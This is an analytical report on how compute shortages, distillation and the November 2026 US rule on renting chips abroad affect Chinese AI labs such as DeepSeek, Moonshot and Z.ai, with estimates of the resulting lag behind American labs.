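DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly described a similar problem to investors on May 20, 2026. A transcript of the meeting spread online in July. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek did not confirm it was authentic. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) printed the transcript with a warning that it came from speech recognition and AI editing, did not separate the speakers and might contain wrong numbers.

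Two news reports make the transcript more believable, though neither confirms its figures. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports about his comments. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cited two people who said Liang had told investors he wanted to train more on domestic chips.

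Liang blamed compute for every difference between Chinese and American labs, including differences in talent, according to minutes Zhang quotes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months, so it probably developed V4 with much less compute. He also said DeepSeek had achieved comparable results 12 to 18 months after the American labs, with about one-twentieth of their compute. In Wallstreetcn's version, *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, his estimates of the lag range from six months to two years within a single answer.

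In that version, Liang also said that researchers with little compute get fewer chances to run experiments and so develop more slowly. DeepSeek had also chosen the size of its models based on what it could afford to train. Chip supply was another limit. Liang said that DeepSeek's purchasing team would be doing extremely well to spend 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) on chips that year, because so few were for sale at a reasonable price.

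Huawei allocated 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Liang reportedly added that those companies needed Huawei more, since DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips." Epoch AI rates an Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100, so the 16,000 chips are equivalent to about 8,000 H100s.

Liang guessed that his competitors' largest models today have about 800 billion active parameters. Training one on 35 trillion tokens would take 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. At the speed and efficiency assumed earlier for the Ascend 950DT, the 200,000 Ascends in his estimate would finish in 86 days, while the 16,000 that Huawei offered would need about three years. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* also reports the 200,000 figure.

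Zhang also reports Liang saying that DeepSeek could not afford such a model even if it spent all its new funding, more than 50 billion yuan, on compute. Chinese prices make this plausible. In October 2026, sellers in China were asking at least 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server. At that price, the 50,000 GB300s he named as the alternative would cost at least 125 billion yuan, assuming eight chips per server. At the American price of $530,000 per server, they would cost $3.3 billion, less than half of what DeepSeek had raised.

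Parts of the call don't support the view that compute limits research. In Momentum Works' translation, Liang says that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips, and that the supply of high-quality labeled data depends mainly on time. The remark about exploratory research fits Barnett's finding that the first test of an idea often takes little compute. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek's researchers can spend about half their working time on their own projects, as long as compute is available.

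### Statements from Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent

Other Chinese researchers have complained publicly about having less compute. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). He said serving customers already took up most of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI and others were putting huge amounts into next-generation research.

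Serving customers was a much smaller burden for the two start-ups. In Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $38 million on inference and $142 million on R&D compute in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $9 million on inference and $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of the year. So a large internet company may have many more chips than a start-up but still have few to spare for experiments.

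Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu, told the same conference that the gap with the United States might be widening, because American companies had many unreleased models. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at Tencent, was more optimistic about China's chances. He thought Chinese labs were very good at getting the most out of a few GPUs but were unwilling to take risks on a new approach.

Yao's explanation is hard to separate from a shortage of compute. A failed trial of 10^23 FLOP uses about 0.1 percent of the experiment compute at the lab with 900 trials and more than 1 percent at the lab with 90, so it is reasonable for the second lab to be more cautious. All these speakers also have some interest in blaming compute, since a shortage excuses a lag and helps justify more funding. But the companies' spending supports the basic claim. Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on R&D compute in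 2025, about 19 times as much as Z.ai spent in the year to June 2025.

### How followers save experiments

A lab can find much of what it needs in published papers, so it doesn't have to repeat every experiment its competitors have done. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3.

Knowing that something is possible also helps. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

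Open models save even more, because a lab can start from the trained parameters and skip pretraining. New staff bring knowledge that papers usually omit, such as which ideas failed, but the richest labs can recruit more easily. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

#### Distillation

In distillation, a lab sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This gives the lab some of the results of experiments run by the stronger model's developer, but it doesn't show how the developer achieved them.

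DeepSeek did this with its R1 and several versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on the science test GPQA.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
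| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens of answers are enough to distill R1. Training the 32-billion-parameter model once on those tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1 percent of a single trial in the budget example. The smaller models keep most of R1's score on MATH but lose much more on AIME and GPQA, so a lab that used only an easy test like MATH would overrate them.

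Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 13 million exchanges with MiniMax, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens from them. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs severalfold across a broad range of tasks, though probably not tenfold. A lab still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well in many settings.

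#### Catching up and leading

Copying can remove the extra disadvantage of running fewer trials. In the budget example, the lab with 90 trials faced an effective 33-fold gap. If it could copy all of the richer lab's improvements, the gap would return to tenfold. If copying also let it spend half its budget on the final run, that run would be half as large as the richer lab's.

Denain and Wu checked the companies' accounts for signs that followers can skip experiments by copying. Such followers would be expected to devote a larger share of their R&D compute to final training runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show a pattern. Even MiniMax uses more than three-quarters of its R&D compute for other work, so copying has not come close to replacing experiments.

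A follower also has to wait for something to copy. After a rival releases a model, the follower must work out which methods matter and then train its own model, which might take three months. Meanwhile, the rival continues its research, and it can keep its best models private or offer them only to selected customers.

To take the lead, a lab has to find something its competitors haven't. A shortage of compute can encourage this, because risky ideas that would save a lot of compute are worth more to a lab that has little. DeepSeek developed its more compact form of attention and its reinforcement-learning method GRPO with far fewer chips than OpenAI or Google had. But it published both, so larger labs can use them too. Epoch AI doesn't rule out a major breakthrough that would let a lab with little compute overtake the leaders. But competitors with ten times the compute might need only a few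 months to copy the method unless the lab could keep it secret.

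## Moonshot and Z.ai after the November 2026 limits on rented chips

To keep up with larger American labs, Chinese start-ups have relied on American models' answers as training data and on Nvidia chips rented in other countries. Both became harder to get in the autumn of 2026. The first reports of the effects concern Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed sources and is about unfinished models.

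### Why Chinese labs rented chips abroad

For years, American law treated selling chips differently from renting them out. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that cloud computing capacity was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But shipping chips to a Chinese company's own data center abroad has required a license since November 2023, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explains. So Moonshot could not easily get chips for its own data center in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to Moonshot.

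Renting was also far cheaper than buying on the black market. In October 2026, sellers in China wanted 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for a Blackwell server, or $375,000 per chip, 5.7 times as much as a B300 in an American server. H200 servers cost roughly twice their 2025 American price. A B300 rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that rate, a lab could rent a B300 for five and a half years for the price of a smuggled Blackwell chip.

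Rents had risen too. IFP's December 2025 figure works out to $5.16 an hour for a B300, so the price increased by half in less than a year. Neither figure is specific to Chinese tenants, and providers that saw a legal risk in serving them may have charged more.

Moonshot rents its training compute and looks for it abroad first, according to 陳's *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a Reuters report. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Renting chips abroad remained possible until November 2026, though suppliers had some warning. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had cited two people who said the Commerce Department was completing a rule against it.

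### Where Chinese labs got their compute

Renting was one of five sources. The table shows their approximate sizes, but the rows can't be added because some count installed chips and others count one year's or one quarter's supply.

| Source | Basis of the estimate | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Older stock | 1.46 million H20s installed by the end of 2025 | 220,000 |
| Licensed imports | $2.4 billion of Hopper chips in the quarter to October 25, 2026 | about 80,000 |
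| Chinese chips | Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Smuggling | 140,000 chips in 2024 | 140,000 if all were H100s |
| Remote access | more than $7 billion of Nvidia chips in one case | 210,000 to 240,000 if all were for rent |

The older stock also includes A100s, A800s and H800s. The smuggling figure is the middle of a wide range from CNAS, which estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally that year.

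Remote access is the hardest to measure because the chips are in other companies' data centers. The $7 billion figure comes from a report by The Information on Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time. The Information reported that his ties to Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data-center company Megaspeed, had enabled at least that much in chip sales to China. The money would have bought about 212,000 H100s at $33,000 each, or 106,000 B300s in complete servers, with the computing power of about 240,000 H100s. Some of the chips may have gone to China itself, so the case could belong partly under smuggling.

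Huawei supplies the most computing power by peak speed, but half its chips in 2026 lack high-bandwidth memory, and Meituan's experience suggests that Ascends deliver much less of their rated speed in training than Nvidia's chips do. The H20s are better suited to generating text than to training. Rented Blackwell chips were therefore more useful for pretraining a large model than their share of the total suggests.

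### What the rule requires

The rule applies when a data center provides "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s, 330 B200s or 220 B300s. The B300 count is lower because the chip's fast 4-bit arithmetic raises its TPP. In 8-bit training, 220 B300s are only as fast as about 500 H100s. A lab that stayed just under the limit with H100s would need almost three years for a training run the size of Kimi K3's.

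Linked data centers count as one. Morrison Foerster explains that "linked" means networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single unit. A lab might still rent several small, unconnected clusters for experiments or for generating text, but they could count as linked if it trained one model across them.

Anyone who exports chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a country needs a license if they know that such a data center will use them. A data center's owner or operator must also get a license if it begins to serve Chinese customers above the limit after its chips have arrived. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case rather than presuming denial, so officials could permit a lot of renting or almost none without changing the rule.

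The second part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any customer there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter export rules.

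The limits also exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online store or videos on a social network. Large internet companies can keep renting chips for this work, and a provider may find it hard to check that the companies don't also use the chips to train language models.

Because the rule controls exports rather than cloud services as such, it appears not to cover chips that stay in American data centers.

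The rule took effect on November 19, when the Bureau of Industry and Security published it, though news reports gave different dates. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that it would take effect in 90 days, but that period applies only to data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
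| November 15, 2026 | Date of the Bureau's press release |
| November 16, 2026 | The Bureau files the text for public inspection |
| November 19, 2026 | Publication; the rule takes effect |
| January 19, 2027 | Last day for public comments |
| February 17, 2027 | Existing providers must have a license to continue |

The text of the rule requires existing providers to obtain a license within 90 days, though 陳 writes that they have 90 days to apply. A provider that continues without one will "face future export restrictions," so the main threat is that it won't get new chips. Some shipments already in transit have a separate 30-day grace period.

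### What has happened so far

Within days, Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report that 陳 cites. By a later count in November, the rental price of a B300 had fallen 7 percent to $7.19, and data centers in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price drop is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, though rental prices can fall for other reasons.

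陳 also reports, citing The Information, that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. At the October price, that sum would have rented about 2,200 B300s for a year, ten times the new limit. Running 90 percent of the time at 40 percent utilization, those chips would have performed about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than twice the estimate for Kimi K3's final run, or about half the compute for a whole development program if the final run takes a fifth of the program's total.

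The effect on Moonshot's models is still a forecast. The company released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the six months between major releases to become twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and that compute in China could not fill the gap. With twelve months between releases, Kimi K4 would arrive around the middle of 2027 instead of in January. The forecast is plausible because, if K4 needs a fixed amount of compute, losing half the supply would double the time Moonshot needs.

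According to 陳, Moonshot has rented more compute in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. Renting in Europe is only a partial solution, since the limit on significant compute applies there too.

Two people told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but it missed that date. One of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

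On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 instead. It reuses an older model of about 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai claims that design changes let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. At 16 bytes per parameter, training GLM-5.5 would require 48 trillion bytes of memory, four times as much as a model of GLM-5.4's size. Holding that much data would take at least 600 H100s, not counting intermediate results, so a rented cluster below the limit could barely fit the model and would take far too long to train it.

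### Less distillation at the same time

American labs had tightened their defenses before the rule came out. In February 2026 Anthropic described software that looks for signs of distillation in its traffic, along with stricter checks on some kinds of accounts. In September it said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it suspected were for distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the companies responsible. If these exchanges were as long as Epoch AI assumed for MiniMax's, they contained about 1.5 trillion tokens, compared with the 4 billion used to distill R1.

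This count comes from Anthropic, which competes with these companies. Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation and credited original improvements to the model's architecture. But *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic have made theirs harder to use.

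Losing distillation and losing compute make each other worse, because distillation saves compute. Suppose a lab takes 100 days to train a model, including 30 days of post-training with distilled answers. If the lab can no longer distill and post-training takes three times as long, the model takes 160 days. If the lab loses half its compute instead, the model takes 200 days. With both losses it takes 320 days, a delay of 220 days. The separate delays add up to 160 days, so the other 60 can't be attributed to either cause alone.

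GLM-5.5 was due in November, but existing providers have until February 17 to get a license. A shortage of rented chips is therefore an unlikely reason for missing the November date, unless providers pulled out early. It is a better explanation for delays in 2027.

The models will provide more evidence. A lab short of compute would probably pretrain smaller models, use less text or reuse an old base model. If a lab were instead short of answers to copy, it could pretrain on schedule but would have trouble with post-training, especially for programming and other tasks where the American models are strong. GLM-5.4 reuses an old base, which is consistent with a shortage of compute, but Z.ai may also have released it to fill the gap while it finished GLM-5.5.

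Comparing companies should help too. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips, so the rule should hardly affect its next model. If that model is also late, something other than the limits on rented compute is probably causing the delays. Z.ai and MiniMax have to publish accounts, which will show whether their spending on compute falls. Price changes complicate this, since a company could spend the same amount on fewer chips.

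### Doubts about enforcement

The rule depends on exporters and data centers knowing who uses their chips, but there can be several companies between Nvidia and the user. The Business Times, citing The New York Times, reported that the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. The Bureau now requires data centers and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, but a front company with no visible Chinese owner could still pass that check.

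The government has also been slow to act on cases it knew about. *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by the China research firm Rhodium Group, recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau. The department also waited months to put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. It added the company and six others in Southeast Asia on November 23, after the scandal became public.

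Chips already abroad are another weakness in the limits. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told legitimate data-center operators that, until further notice, they did not have to stop using the chips they had. The November rule puts more pressure on operators, but Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's claims about whether earlier deployments were legal contestable. A data center that doesn't need new American chips soon might decide to keep its Chinese customers.

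Nvidia's halt and Moonshot's cancelled deal make early enforcement look stricter than this history would suggest. But suppliers may be especially careful while the scandal is fresh, and the first real test comes in February.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium estimated how the compute gap would change under two policies, comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies.

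In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal with China that lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud providers. In the second, the government enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licenses for H200s. Rhodium thinks a coherent policy requires ending smuggling and unregulated renting in either case. The table shows the ratio of American to Chinese compute in each scenario.

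| Policy | 2027 | 2030, slow growth in Chinese chip production | 2030, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium calculates that strict enforcement would raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 from 6 to 12. If the American total stays about the same, Chinese companies would lose half their compute, which implies that rented chips, smuggled chips and H200s would otherwise supply about as much as all their other sources combined.

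Under strict enforcement, the gap in 2030 depends mostly on how fast China's own chip production grows. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the restrictions to limit access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own. If strict enforcement caused fast growth and a deal led to slow growth, the gap in 2030 would be 5 either way, and the controls would have increased the US advantage for only a few years. If production grows slowly regardless, as Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei suggests, strict enforcement more than triples the gap.

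Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between the two scenarios. It expects rivalries among the president's advisers and fear of Chinese retaliation to keep the government from committing to either.

### How many months behind

Estimates of the lag before the rule vary with the method. Allen put DeepSeek about half a year behind in January 2025. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In the leaked call, Liang estimated DeepSeek's lag at 12 to 18 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the lag after the rule at up to nine months, only slightly more than Epoch AI's earlier average.

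If the compute needed for a given result falls fourfold per year, a lab with half the compute should reach it six months later. By that rough rule, a sixfold gap in compute would mean a lag of more than 15 months, about twice the seven months Epoch AI measured. Chinese labs have evidently made up much of the difference by copying, by training more efficiently or by concentrating their chips on fewer models. A sixfold gap is about 2.6 halvings, so the measured lag works out to a little under three months per halving. Liang's figures, a lag of 12 to 18 months with a twentieth of the compute, work out to three to four months per halving.

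Doubling the gap would therefore add about three or four months to the lag if Chinese labs can keep copying as before, and perhaps six if they can't. This assumes that a single lab's gap is close to the national one, which is doubtful for Moonshot because it depends heavily on rented chips.

A longer interval between releases also raises the average age of a lab's latest model, from three months with a release every six months to six months with a release every twelve. Even if Kimi K4 is as close to the frontier on its release day as K3 was, Moonshot's customers will on average be using a model three months further behind.
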